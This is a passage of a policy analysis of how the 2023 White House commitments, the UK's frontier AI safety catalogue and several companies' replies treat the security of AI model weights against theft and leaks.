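# Model weight security in the UK's 2023 frontier AI safety processes and the 2024 Seoul commitments

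## What are model weights, and what had companies promised before October 2023?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, so AI companies that sell access to their models try to keep the weights to themselves. Since 2023 some of them have also made voluntary promises to governments that they will. Seven companies made such a promise at the White House in July 2023, and the same seven described their security to the British government before its AI Safety Summit that November. The UK Government announced in May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to further commitments in Seoul.

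### What is in the file

A language model is a network of simple computing units. Each connection between two units carries a number that sets how strongly one affects the other, and training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the network's output is useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as these connection strengths and uses "parameters" for all the learned numbers, including offsets known as biases. In security, "weights" usually means all the learned numbers, and RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, uses the word this way.

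The size of the file is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. One trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Sending the file over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours, which gives a company some chance of noticing. RAND therefore considers size an advantage for defenders, and expects the files to grow.

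A model also depends on source code (the written instructions for training and running it), an architecture (the layout of the network before training) and training data. These are harder to keep secret than the weights and less useful to a thief. Many engineers need to know the architecture, and RAND notes that one of them could memorize it and take it out of the company. Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from firms that also sell to others. A thief with all three would still have to pay for the training run. RAND cites estimates that this cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

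Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost. RAND lists only two other things the thief would need, the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

Besides the size of the weights, defenders benefit from the fact that many staff and programs use the weights but few need to read the whole file. A company can therefore put the file behind interfaces that permit use and block copying. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, which makes it hard to isolate the machines that store the weights from the internet.

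### Why a lost copy stays lost

Most customers of a commercial model never receive its weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on machines that the developer controls. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. In each case, the developer can watch for misuse, block an account, or fix a fault for everyone at once. The developer can do none of this when someone has the weights and runs the model on their own hardware.

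The developer also cannot get the file back. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that when a company publishes weights on purpose, a hosting site can take the file down, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on by other means. Bengio and colleagues think takedowns deter casual users but not determined ones. The same is true of a stolen copy, except that the developer may not know it exists.

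Someone who steals a commercial model's weights can also get around its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, which a thief can leave behind. Others are trained into the model, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary with the weights could remove these and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. The usual method is fine-tuning, either on harmful examples or to undo the earlier safety training.

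Some safeguards are harder to remove. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model contains less dangerous knowledge to extract. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times as well as defences added after training. Filtering may also remove some useful abilities. For most models, though, it seems right to assume that anyone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals.

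### How weights get out

An outside thief, whether an amateur hacker or a state intelligence service, has to break in. Specialists worry most about the best-resourced attackers, and Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) judges that a model used only inside a company is probably no easier for outsiders to steal than one already serving customers, and possibly harder.

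An insider already has a working password and knows where things are. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on tampered AI models, illustrates the danger with the case of a Google employee whom the Justice Department charged with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China. The case shows that insiders take valuable AI material, though not that anyone took weights.

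Weights can also leak without a break-in, through carelessness or because someone who received them legitimately passes them on. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the best in the world, and considered a second case arguable. It cited press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two findings are compatible if leaks don't count as thefts. But a careful thief would leave no public evidence, so the absence of known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened.

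Finally, a company may publish its weights deliberately, as the French developer Mistral did when it released its model Mixtral 8x7b over the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Such open-weight models let researchers and smaller firms study and adapt systems they could not afford to train. Publishing weights raises the same worries about lost control, but it is not a security failure, and there is no point in guarding individual copies of a model that is already public. A promise to protect weights therefore has to allow for companies that intend to publish them.

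### The White House promise of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The third, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has this heading:

> "Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights"

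Under it, the companies promised to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property for their business". They would limit access to "those whose job function requires it" and set up "a robust insider threat detection program" that was "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". They would also store and handle the weights in "an appropriately secure environment" to reduce the risk of an unapproved release.

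This is a relative standard. A company meets it by guarding its weights as well as it guards its other most valuable secrets. The companies did not name the attackers they meant to stop, and the clause does not require them to publish their security measures or let anyone check them. But there was little to measure against in July 2023, and RAND did not finalize its scale of five security levels until 2024.

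The appeal to intellectual property is probably the bigger weakness. Companies have always had a commercial reason to protect their models, and RAND distinguishes this from the newer concern that future models could matter for national security. If a criminal group or a hostile state misuses a stolen model, much of the damage falls on people with no stake in the company, so a developer that bases its security spending on its own possible losses may spend too little.

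The commitments were also narrow in scope. Where they concerned particular models, they applied only to ones "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier. Read literally, this covered GPT-4's successor but not GPT-4. OpenAI was unlikely to secure one and neglect the other, but it had not promised to secure GPT-4. Warner (2023), a US senator, wrote to all seven chief executives on 16 August, urging them to extend the commitments to their less capable models, which he thought could be the ones most often misused and compromised.

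The companies did not settle when model weights should be released openly. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, calls weights "the most essential part of an AI system" and says the companies agreed that they should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by Ee and O'Brien for the research group GovAI, notes that this gives no guidance on how a company should decide. It attributes the gap to disagreement among the companies, since Meta had been publishing advanced models while most of the others were reluctant to. Because the promise to protect weights covered only unreleased ones, Meta and the more reluctant companies could all sign it without changing their plans.

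In their own announcements, Amazon repeated the clause's heading and OpenAI reprinted its full text in *Moving AI governance forward*. Microsoft (2023) published its own longer list, saying it would encrypt weights in storage and in transit "where applicable" and monitor for unauthorised access or exfiltration (copying out of its systems) by insiders and outsiders. These measures are more concrete than anything in the shared text, although encryption in storage and in transit does not by itself protect weights while a machine is running the model.

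Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). ExecutiveBiz's *8 Companies Commit to White House's Responsible AI Development Efforts* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The September text, published as the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same weight clause as the July text. The companies intended the July commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

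### How the UK came to ask

Meanwhile, the UK Government was preparing the first AI Safety Summit, set for 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, opened formal engagement in early September, and two representatives of the Prime Minister, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began talks with other countries and leading AI companies. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) sets out five objectives, including identifying measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer.

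The UK government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. This definition is slightly wider than the American one, because it includes models on a par with GPT-4, which the White House commitments did not cover.

In September Donelan asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies in nine areas, one of which was "security controls including securing model weights". Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* reproduces answers that the company sent in a letter dated 5 October.

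Much of this was familiar to the companies. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) notes that many of the nine areas relate to its July commitments. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of possible safety practices, traces six of its nine processes, including weight security, to the July commitments. The companies had already said that they would protect their weights, and the UK government was now asking them how.

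Donelan had no rule to enforce. The government described the catalogue as a point of reference and not as "policy that must be enacted" in its press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. A minister later told the UK Parliament that the government had worked with the companies and encouraged them to publish.

The companies' answers and the catalogue were published together that day. The press release lists six companies, but the UK Government's page of links to the policies lists seven, adding Inflection. The same seven made voluntary commitments to the White House in July. None of the eight companies that joined in September is on the page.

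The summit ended with a chair's statement, issued by the UK Government on 2 November, that left several of the more ambitious safety proposals to later meetings hosted by South Korea and France. The Seoul commitments came out of the first of these meetings.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make the White House commitments, including the clause on weights |
| 16 August 2023 | Senator Warner urges the seven to cover their less capable models too |
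| Early September 2023 | Donelan opens formal engagement for the UK summit |
| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies join the White House commitments |
| September 2023 | Donelan asks leading developers for their safety policies |
| 5 October 2023 | Anthropic dates its reply to the UK |
| 27 October 2023 | The UK publishes its catalogue, and the companies publish their policies |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
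| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul |

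## What did the UK catalogue say about securing weights?

The catalogue is a policy paper of about 45 pages that describes nine safety processes and requires none of them. The UK Government offered it as a "potential menu" from which a very small number of companies at the cutting edge could choose the practices that suited their models, and wrote that it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination. The government also intended it for people who wanted to read the companies' own safety policies and needed some idea of what a good one might contain.

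The UK Government had reasons to be tentative in the catalogue. It acknowledged in its press release that best practices for frontier AI safety did not yet exist. Some companies already followed some of the practices in the catalogue, but other practices were still ideas under discussion in universities and civil society, and the government warned that some might prove "technically infeasible or undesirable". RAND, the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for the Governance of AI and other outside groups gave comments and suggestions. The companies saw the text before publication.

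The nine processes contain 42 practices between them, and security has more than any other process.

| Process | Where it came from | Practices |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | A new framework that several companies had begun to use | 7 |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | July 2023 commitments | 4 |
| Model reporting and information sharing | July 2023 commitments | 3 |
| Security controls including securing model weights | July 2023 commitments | 8 |
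| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | July 2023 commitments | 3 |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | July 2023 commitments | 3 |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | July 2023 commitments | 4 |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Added by the UK | 6 |
| Data input controls and audits | Added by the UK | 4 |

Some readers treated the catalogue as a standard. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues counted the same 42 practices and described them as ones that companies "should be following". Treating the practices this way is reasonable for comparing companies, but it goes further than the government did, and a company that skipped a practice had not broken any promise to the UK.

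### In what sense security was a core practice

The government called security controls "key underpinnings for the safety of an AI system" because someone might steal a model "potentially before important safeguards have been applied". Developers usually train a model first and teach it to refuse harmful requests afterwards, so a thief who takes the weights early gets a version that hasn't learned to refuse. Several other processes in the catalogue, such as preventing misuse, also depend on the weights staying with the developer.

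The UK Government said that the order of the processes did not indicate their importance, and it set no minimum. So a company could have adopted the other eight processes and left out security without departing from the catalogue.

The government also defined the purpose of security broadly. It listed the harms that should make a company treat AI security as "mission critical": physical damage, loss of business operations, leaks of confidential information, reputational damage and legal challenge. Apart from physical damage, these are mostly losses to the company itself. The July 2023 commitments had the same weakness. Other parts of the catalogue discuss harm to the public from a stolen model, but the security chapter hardly does.

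### The eight security practices

The list starts with ordinary cyber security for the whole AI system, from design to decommissioning. Companies should get their data, software and hardware from trusted sources, check their suppliers regularly and hold those suppliers to the same standards as themselves. The government's example was the SolarWinds breach, in which attackers hid malicious code in a software update that thousands of organisations installed. Suppliers also affect the security of weights, since many developers train and run their models on another company's machines.

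This practice also includes testing models against attacks such as poisoning, model inversion and "model stealing". Poisoning means tampering with the training data, and model inversion means recovering private training data from a model. Researchers generally use "model stealing" to mean querying a model many times and building an imitation from its answers, rather than stealing its weights. A model could resist all these attacks and still have its weights stolen from a poorly protected server.

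The second practice bears most directly on weights. Companies should work out what their AI assets are worth to them and protect each kind "as appropriate". The government's examples of assets are models, data, prompts, software, documentation and assessments, including assessments of a model's potentially unsafe capabilities. Companies should be able to track, authenticate and secure these assets, keep a record of versions, and return to a known safe state after a compromise. Returning to a safe state helps if an attacker has altered a model, but not if they have copied it, because restoring the original doesn't affect the copy.

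The government also asked companies to train developers, system owners and senior leaders in secure AI practices. It noted that AI development and cyber security are different skills, so building a team with both takes time. It also asked companies to consider what would happen to users and society if someone misused a model or it behaved unexpectedly. This is useful, though it assumes the developer still controls the model.

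The government said companies should have an incident response plan and responders trained in AI-related problems. It treated incidents as inevitable and said planning limits the damage. It did not discuss what a company could usefully do once a copy of its weights was outside its control, the incident where ordinary recovery plans help least.

Monitoring, the fifth practice, has a similar gap. Companies should measure how well their models perform, because a decline may mean that someone has attacked the system, and they should log what users send in, because some attacks depend on repeated queries. Neither measure would catch someone copying the weights, because theft doesn't change a model's performance and a thief with access to the storage system doesn't need to query the model. The obvious check is to watch for large transfers of data out of the company's network, which the government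 did not mention here. Microsoft had already told the White House in July that it would monitor for exfiltration.

The sixth practice is more about protecting customers than preventing theft. Companies should tell users which parts of security are their responsibility, make the safest settings the default and deliver security updates as a normal part of the product. They should release models only after security evaluations, and give outside researchers a way to report flaws without legal risk. The government called this approach Secure by Design and linked to guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

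The last two practices concern the organisation as a whole. "Protective security" means combining physical, personnel and cyber security, so that a company that encrypts its files also locks its server room. The UK Government set out a sequence for doing this. A company first identifies and classifies its important assets, then identifies threats, which may include terrorism and hostile states as well as local threats. It assesses the risks and records them in a register, writes a strategy and a prioritised plan, and reviews its measures when circumstances change.

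Personnel security addresses insiders, whom the government described as attractive recruits for anyone seeking valuable material. The government asked for board-level responsibility for personnel security and for screening of everyone with access to the organisation's assets, including temporary and contract workers. The level of screening should depend on an assessment of the role. Companies should train staff, give them clear ways to report concerns, and watch for security or personal problems throughout a person's career. Of the eight practices, this one probably does the most to secure weights without mentioning them, because encryption and firewalls offer little protection against an employee with a legitimate reason to open the file.

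### The two agencies behind the guidance

For much of the detail, the government referred companies to two of its agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on protecting computer systems. The UK government's *National Protective Security Authority* page describes the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) as the national technical authority for physical and personnel security. The NPSA is part of MI5, the domestic security service, and was seven months old when the catalogue came out. The Home Office's announcement of the agency, *National Protective Security Authority begins work* (2023), mentioned state-sponsored theft of research as one of the threats.

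The catalogue links to NCSC guidance on assessing supply chains, to NPSA guidance on procurement, insider risk, personnel security and risk management, and to joint advice called Secure Innovation for technology companies and their investors. The catalogue gave the two agencies no power to inspect anyone, and companies could choose whether to follow their advice.

This advice was mostly general, and the practices on protective security and personnel contain nothing specific to AI. The government was probably right that existing good practice was "a strong foundation", because stealing a weight file has a lot in common with stealing any other valuable file. It also recognised that AI needed additional measures, but those it described mostly addressed attacks through a model's inputs and training data rather than theft of the weights.

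In November 2023, a few weeks after the catalogue, the NCSC published separate guidelines for secure AI system development. By February 2024, the NPSA was running campaigns to help emerging technology companies protect valuable AI-related intellectual property, according to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

### How little of the chapter is about weights

The five-page security chapter mentions weights in its title and in a one-line summary of the second practice, which is for companies to understand their assets, "including training data and model weights". When the government described the same practice in full two pages later, it omitted that phrase and referred only to "models".

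The July commitments included a promise to limit access to weights to people whose jobs required it. The security chapter has no equivalent, although a company doing the role-based assessments in the eighth practice might well arrive at the same rule. The chapter also doesn't mention encryption. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from an industry body, recommends controlling access to weights, encrypting them in storage and in transit, and extending security controls to wherever a model is distributed. It also names suitable encryption standards. The government probably left these measures out because it expected the NCSC's general guidance to cover them. Any security team would have known about them in 2023, so the novelty of AI doesn't explain the omission.

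The government also did not say, under the security heading, whether companies should publish weights. MIRI, a research institute that wants an indefinite pause in progress towards smarter-than-human AI, published *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), which approved of the heading but wanted it to be "super explicit" that humanity could not survive the open release of weights indefinitely. In other chapters, the government acknowledged the risks of open release but thought that the benefits for research, including safety research, might sometimes outweigh them.

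### What the other chapters add

The strongest passages on weights are in the chapter on responsible capability scaling, the idea that a company should decide in advance what it will do when its models reach certain levels of risk. The UK Government wrote there that "even the possession of some models may be dangerous", whether or not the company deploys them, because the company may be unable to stop "a bad actor obtaining the model weights". Other models might pose a significant risk only once the company released them widely or irreversibly.

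If having the weights file is already dangerous, a developer needs protection in place before the file exists, rather than deciding how carefully to guard the model after training and testing it. The government therefore asked companies to assess risks before development as well as before deployment, since someone might leak or steal a high-risk model that the company never meant to release. It also suggested that at some risk thresholds, a company might put information security controls in place before its own staff use a model.

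In the same chapter, the government asks companies to prepare to pause development or deployment if they reach a threshold without the safeguards they had agreed on. A company following these passages together could commit to stop training a model it cannot protect. The government never stated this as a rule for weights, and a company would have to choose both the threshold and the controls itself. Such a commitment would still be more demanding than anything in the security chapter, and it is close to what some companies later wrote into their safety frameworks.

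In the chapter on evaluations, the government said independent evaluators should have extensive access, including the ability to fine-tune a model and test versions without safety measures, because thieves and users of leaked models could do both. But it warned that letting evaluators download models onto their own hardware makes theft and leaks more likely. Unless there is adequate security against wide distribution, it suggested, evaluators could be limited to interfaces that prevent exfiltration, such as an API. It also suggested checking evaluators' identities and watermarking their copies.

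These aims are compatible if the developer provides secure machines on which evaluators can fine-tune the model without taking it away, and the government did mention giving evaluators access to suitable infrastructure. Achieving both aims is harder in practice, because every additional kind of access gives an attacker another way in. People were still working on the problem in 2026, when *Secure third party access to frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, included a matrix of types of access and their risks.

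Finally, in the chapter on reporting, the government asked companies to tell the relevant authorities about security incidents and near-misses, including "any compromise to the security of the organisation or its systems". A theft of weights would clearly count, and a foiled attempt should too. A report could give the dates and location, the models involved, the people responsible and how the company might have avoided the incident. Companies could publish a less detailed version. They might also describe their cybersecurity measures to security agencies, which could then look for weaknesses.

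Reports of near-misses would show how often attackers try to steal weights and how close they get. But the catalogue did not name the body that companies should report break-ins to. The government used "relevant government authorities" as a placeholder, and acknowledged that the right institutions might not exist yet.

### Following one weight file

Suppose a company trains a frontier model in a rented data centre and wants an outside group to test it for dangerous abilities before release.

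Before training starts, the company should assess the model's risks, including theft. It should share a high-level description of the model with the government and explain why the training run is acceptably safe. It should also check the data centre's security, because the owner is a supplier. The government asked companies to hold suppliers to the same security standards as themselves, so the company decides how secure the data centre must be for a model of this kind, and a company with low standards can accept a supplier with weak security.

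Training takes weeks or months, and the company saves copies of the model along the way so it can recover from a crash. Each copy is a partly trained model worth stealing, especially late in training. Under the second practice, the company should track these copies and keep them secure. It should also test the model at intervals, and if the results are worse than expected, it can pause or change the training run. The catalogue contains no advice on how many copies to keep, when to delete old ones or whether to encrypt them.

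Once the finished weights file is in storage, the practices on protective and personnel security apply, so the company classifies the file as an important asset, decides which roles need access to it and screens the people in them. Another common safeguard is multi-party authorization, under which no employee can open or move the file without a colleague's approval. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought that Microsoft could have shown more commitment to securing weights by using this safeguard. The suggestion is sensible, but the government had not listed multi-party authorization in its catalogue.

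If a model has crossed one of the company's risk thresholds, the company might have to add security controls before its own researchers can use it. The government gave no advice about protecting weights while the model is running, beyond its general request for good infrastructure.

The evaluation chapter gives companies fairly clear advice on access for outside evaluators. An evaluator should work through an interface that prevents copying, unless there is adequate security for a download. If the evaluator needs to fine-tune the model, the company can arrange this on machines it controls. If the company hands over a copy, it should consider checking who the evaluator is and watermarking the copy, which might later show where a leaked file came from but can't prevent the leak. The company still has to judge what "adequate" means, and the government did not suggest that anyone check its judgement.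 It also did not say how long an evaluator may keep a copy, or how the company can confirm that the evaluator has deleted it.

If the file leaks from the evaluator's machines, the company should follow its incident plan and report the leak to the authorities. The government asked for reports of severe incidents as soon as possible, but set no deadline in hours or days. It said companies could share some details of incidents with other AI organisations and make high-level details public, but it didn't ask them to warn other developers or the public about a dangerous model in circulation.

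### What the catalogue gave nobody to measure

The government told companies to identify threats and mentioned hostile states, but it did not say whether a frontier developer should expect to withstand attacks by those states. A company can therefore do everything in the security chapter and still not know which attackers it can stop. "Proportionate" security could mean keeping out a lone criminal or a foreign intelligence service. These are very different projects, and the choice between them determines most of the cost.

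RAND's 2024 report offered a way to make this choice explicit. It identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report estimates how feasible each one is for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations, and defines security levels to match. RAND had published only an interim report in 2023, but the British government could still have said in a sentence what kind of attacker it had in mind.

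The security practices also lack tests for whether a company has followed them. In the chapter on capability scaling, the government wanted companies to define risk thresholds so specifically that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one, but it asked for nothing similar in security. If one company encrypted its weights and let ten engineers read them, while another kept them on a drive open to its entire research staff, both could say they had taken "appropriate action" to protect their assets, and the text gives no way to decide which was right.

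This looseness has some merit, because companies differ in size and in how they store their models, attackers change their methods, and a detailed public list of controls would quickly go out of date and could help an attacker. A government could still name an attacker to defend against, or ask for a confidential check by an outside expert. The UK government did ask for external verification of capability scaling policies, and that verification might cover security if a company had made security part of its policy.

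The government set no deadline for companies to adopt the practices. The closest it came to a timetable was a suggestion that companies might update information about their internal governance every 12 months.

The UK government expected to revise the catalogue regularly, and in February 2024 it promised an updated version by the end of the year. As of January 2026, the UK Government page for the catalogue listed no update after 27 October 2023. Also in January 2026, the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) listed theft of models, including their weights, first among the things a successful attack could involve. In it, the government asked industry for ideas on preventing unauthorised copying, protecting data while a machine is using it and detecting exfiltration inside AI data centres.

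## What did the seven companies answer?

The UK government's question about security was broader than the heading suggests. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) quotes each question before the company's reply. The government first warned that access to models, their weights and some of the materials used to make them (such as architecture and algorithms, training data and details of infrastructure) "could potentially be misused to cause harm". It then asked for "any policies and practices" for protecting systems and information from theft, damage or loss, and for ensuring that only "authorised and trusted parties" could access them.

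A company could answer the security question truthfully and at length by describing its ordinary cyber security and barely mentioning weights. In its question on misuse, the government asked how quickly companies responded to problems and how they measured whether their monitoring worked. It asked for no similar evidence on security, so companies could list their controls without saying how well those controls worked.

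One way to separate concrete controls from general assurances is to ask whether an inspector with full access to the company could verify them. An inspector could check whether a second engineer reviews every code change, but not whether security is "robust". By this test, Amazon named more than a dozen concrete measures, and Anthropic named none on the page it wrote for the UK.

### Six companies or seven

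Inflection, an American start-up building a "personal AI" for consumers, was the one company missing from the press release of 27 October. The UK Government's page of links has the same date but includes it.

The most likely explanation is that Inflection published its policy late. Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) dates from 30 October, three days after the press release and two days before the summit. On 31 October Nate Soares of MIRI called the company "a late addition to the list" and left it out of his review of the answers. The government probably added the link when the policy arrived and kept the page's original date. The UK Government's *Policy Updates* (2023), a page on the summit's website, also has links for seven companies, with an entry on security for each. So six companies had published by 27 October, and Inflection followed before the summit opened.

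Google DeepMind wrote that the Technology Secretary had asked about seven areas, while the government and Anthropic both counted nine. DeepMind still covered all nine, combining vulnerability reports and misuse monitoring in one chapter, so the difference does not affect its security answer.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and the weights they share

OpenAI (2023) gave the clearest account of who holds its weights. It said it does not distribute the weights of its most powerful models to anyone except Microsoft, its technology partner, and that everyone else uses those models through an API. This policy rules out leaks in which a customer or research partner passes on a copy it received legitimately. The statement covers only the most powerful models, so OpenAI remained free to publish weaker ones.

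OpenAI wrote much less about protection inside the two companies. In its answer on research, it reported that it was continuing to invest in protecting its unreleased weights, but it named none of the safeguards. Its wording was almost the same as the heading of the White House clause, and OpenAI (2025) used much the same phrase in an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

The other concrete items in OpenAI's answer are ways of checking security. OpenAI had undergone a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, in which an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The company decides which systems the audit will cover, and the auditor checks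 the controls rather than trying to defeat them. A good report is therefore decent evidence that a company follows its own procedures, but weak evidence that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

It's also unclear how much this audit had to do with weights. OpenAI mentioned it in a passage about "commercially reasonable" measures to protect personal information, and didn't specify whether it covered the machines that train and store its models. Customers and "other stakeholders" could view the company's controls and audit reports through an online portal, so some outsiders may have known whether it did.

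Penetration tests are closer to a real theft attempt, because specialists try to break into a company's systems and then report how they did it. OpenAI wrote that its own staff and outside firms regularly ran such tests. It did not describe the testers' skill, how long they had or which systems they were allowed to attack, all of which affect how much a test reveals.

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, handled much of the work of protecting OpenAI's weights. Microsoft wrote that OpenAI was developing its new frontier models on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, and it advised people to read the two companies' answers together.

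Microsoft covered weights directly in one sentence. It said that, as promised in July, it encrypts them in storage and in transit "where applicable" and applies stricter controls where the risk is higher, for example to highly capable models.

The part about highly capable models may be the most important, because it means that protection should increase as models improve. But Microsoft did not explain which controls become stricter or at what level of capability. It could have used the capability thresholds it had already agreed on with OpenAI, which trigger a review by a joint Deployment Safety Board before a model's release. OpenAI noted that this board made decisions about deployment, not about earlier steps such as whether to train a model at all. A review just before release would also come late for security, because the weights would already have existed for some time.

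Microsoft was more specific about its buildings. Its data centres have outer and inner perimeters, with tighter security at each level. Staff need an approved business reason to enter, and their permission expires. The company keeps records of access requests and checks them for anything unusual. The access rules follow the principle of least privilege, giving each person only the access their work requires.

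These measures make it hard to walk out with a drive, but they don't stop someone from copying the file over a network. Microsoft listed other measures that address this threat: identity and access controls, monitoring for external and internal threats, rapid response to incidents and "simulated attack path analysis". The last means working out how an intruder who has taken over one machine could move from there to something more valuable. Even an ordinary employee's laptop that holds no weights matters a great deal if it can connect to a server that does.

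Microsoft also requires threat modelling for all its products under its Security Development Lifecycle, its standard procedure for building software securely. In threat modelling, a team works out how someone might attack the system it is building and how to prevent it. Microsoft had updated the requirement to cover threats specific to AI, and had helped create a public catalogue of such threats with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Threat modelling helps protect weights if the team treats their theft as one of the threats, but Microsoft didn't specify whether teams had to.

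At the end of its security answer, Microsoft said that since July it had linked its internal rules on responsible AI to the Security Development Lifecycle, so that people following either process would take account of the other. This administrative change may well have been useful, but it doesn't show whether the weights were any safer than in July.

### Amazon's long list

Amazon also mentioned weights in only one sentence, writing that its logical and physical security protected its Titan models, "including their weights". Titan was Amazon's family of language models, and "logical" security means controlling access through software and networks. The rest of the answer describes that security in more detail than any other company's answer, except perhaps Microsoft's.

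Everyone at Amazon who logs in has to use phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. This requires a proof of identity besides a password, such as a physical security key, that doesn't work on a fake login page. Amazon also automatically issues short-lived credentials for programs that need to use other programs, so that it doesn't have to rely on passwords or keys that stay valid for years. Someone who steals a short-lived credential has less time to use it. Stolen logins are a common way into a company, so these two controls probably do more to protect model weights than many of the measures designed specifically for AI.

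Amazon combined them with zero trust. Under this approach, people and programs have to prove who they are, and that their devices are trustworthy, before they can open an application or a set of data, even if they are already on the company's network. In older networks, anyone who got past the outer defences could often move around inside with little further checking. Tenant isolation similarly keeps each customer's work separate from other customers' work on shared machines.

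Amazon also requires a second engineer to inspect code before it can be added to a product. Automated security tests run on every addition, and a central team tries to break into the service before release. The second engineer's inspection matters for model weights because an insider who could change software unobserved might write a program to send the weights elsewhere. But Amazon didn't mention multi-party authorization for opening or copying the weights themselves.

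Amazon guards against insiders with monitoring tools and a security team of former law enforcement staff who investigate signs of misbehaviour. It also has tools that reduce employees' need to handle sensitive data directly. Amazon presented these tools mainly as a way to avoid mistakes, but they are also well suited to protecting model weights, because few employees ever need to read the whole file.

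Amazon's rules for data centres are much like Microsoft's. Employees who don't normally work in the building have to apply with a business justification, and the permission covers a limited period and only the part of the building they need. Amazon screens the staff who do work there, logs their access, and monitors the sites around the clock.

Amazon was less clear about whether it encrypts model weights. In its answer on data, it wrote that it encrypts all the training data for Titan, in transit and in storage. In its answer on security, it wrote that it protects data according to how it has classified them and uses encryption "where appropriate". It didn't say how it classifies weights or whether it encrypts them. It very likely does, since it would be odd to protect the training data more carefully than the model.

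Amazon also made no statement about the weights of other companies' models on its Bedrock cloud service, although at least one of those models was more capable than its own. In October 2023, Bedrock gave customers access to models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude as well as Amazon's Titan. Claude's weights were presumably kept on Amazon's machines, so their security depended partly on Amazon. Amazon's general controls would have applied to them too.

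Amazon also lets customers fine-tune models on Bedrock. Each customer who does so gets a private copy of the base model. This helps protect the customer's privacy, but it gives Amazon more copies to keep track of.

Amazon had some reason to treat Titan like any other valuable product. It had assessed whether Titan made serious harm more likely or more severe than internet access alone did, and concluded that Titan posed no added safety risk. If that was right, a theft would mainly have cost Amazon money, and good commercial security was a sensible response. It is harder to decide what to do when a later model fails the same assessment. Amazon discussed the difficulty of measuring capabilities and relating them to risk, but it did not commit to stronger security for more dangerous models.

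### Google DeepMind's plan for stronger models

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, mentions weights only in the title of its security chapter. The chapter does raise theft at the start, predicting that as frontier models grow more powerful, "we will see increased attempts to disrupt, degrade, deceive, and steal them". The rest mostly describes Google's security as a whole.

Google trains and stores DeepMind's models on its own infrastructure, so DeepMind has one fewer supplier to worry about than OpenAI, which relied on Microsoft. Google's detection and response staff hand over between time zones so that someone is always on duty, and they include a dedicated team for insider threats and abuse. Google DeepMind did not explain what that team looks for, but an inspector could verify that a permanent team exists, and describing one is a clearer answer than promising to take insider threats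 seriously.

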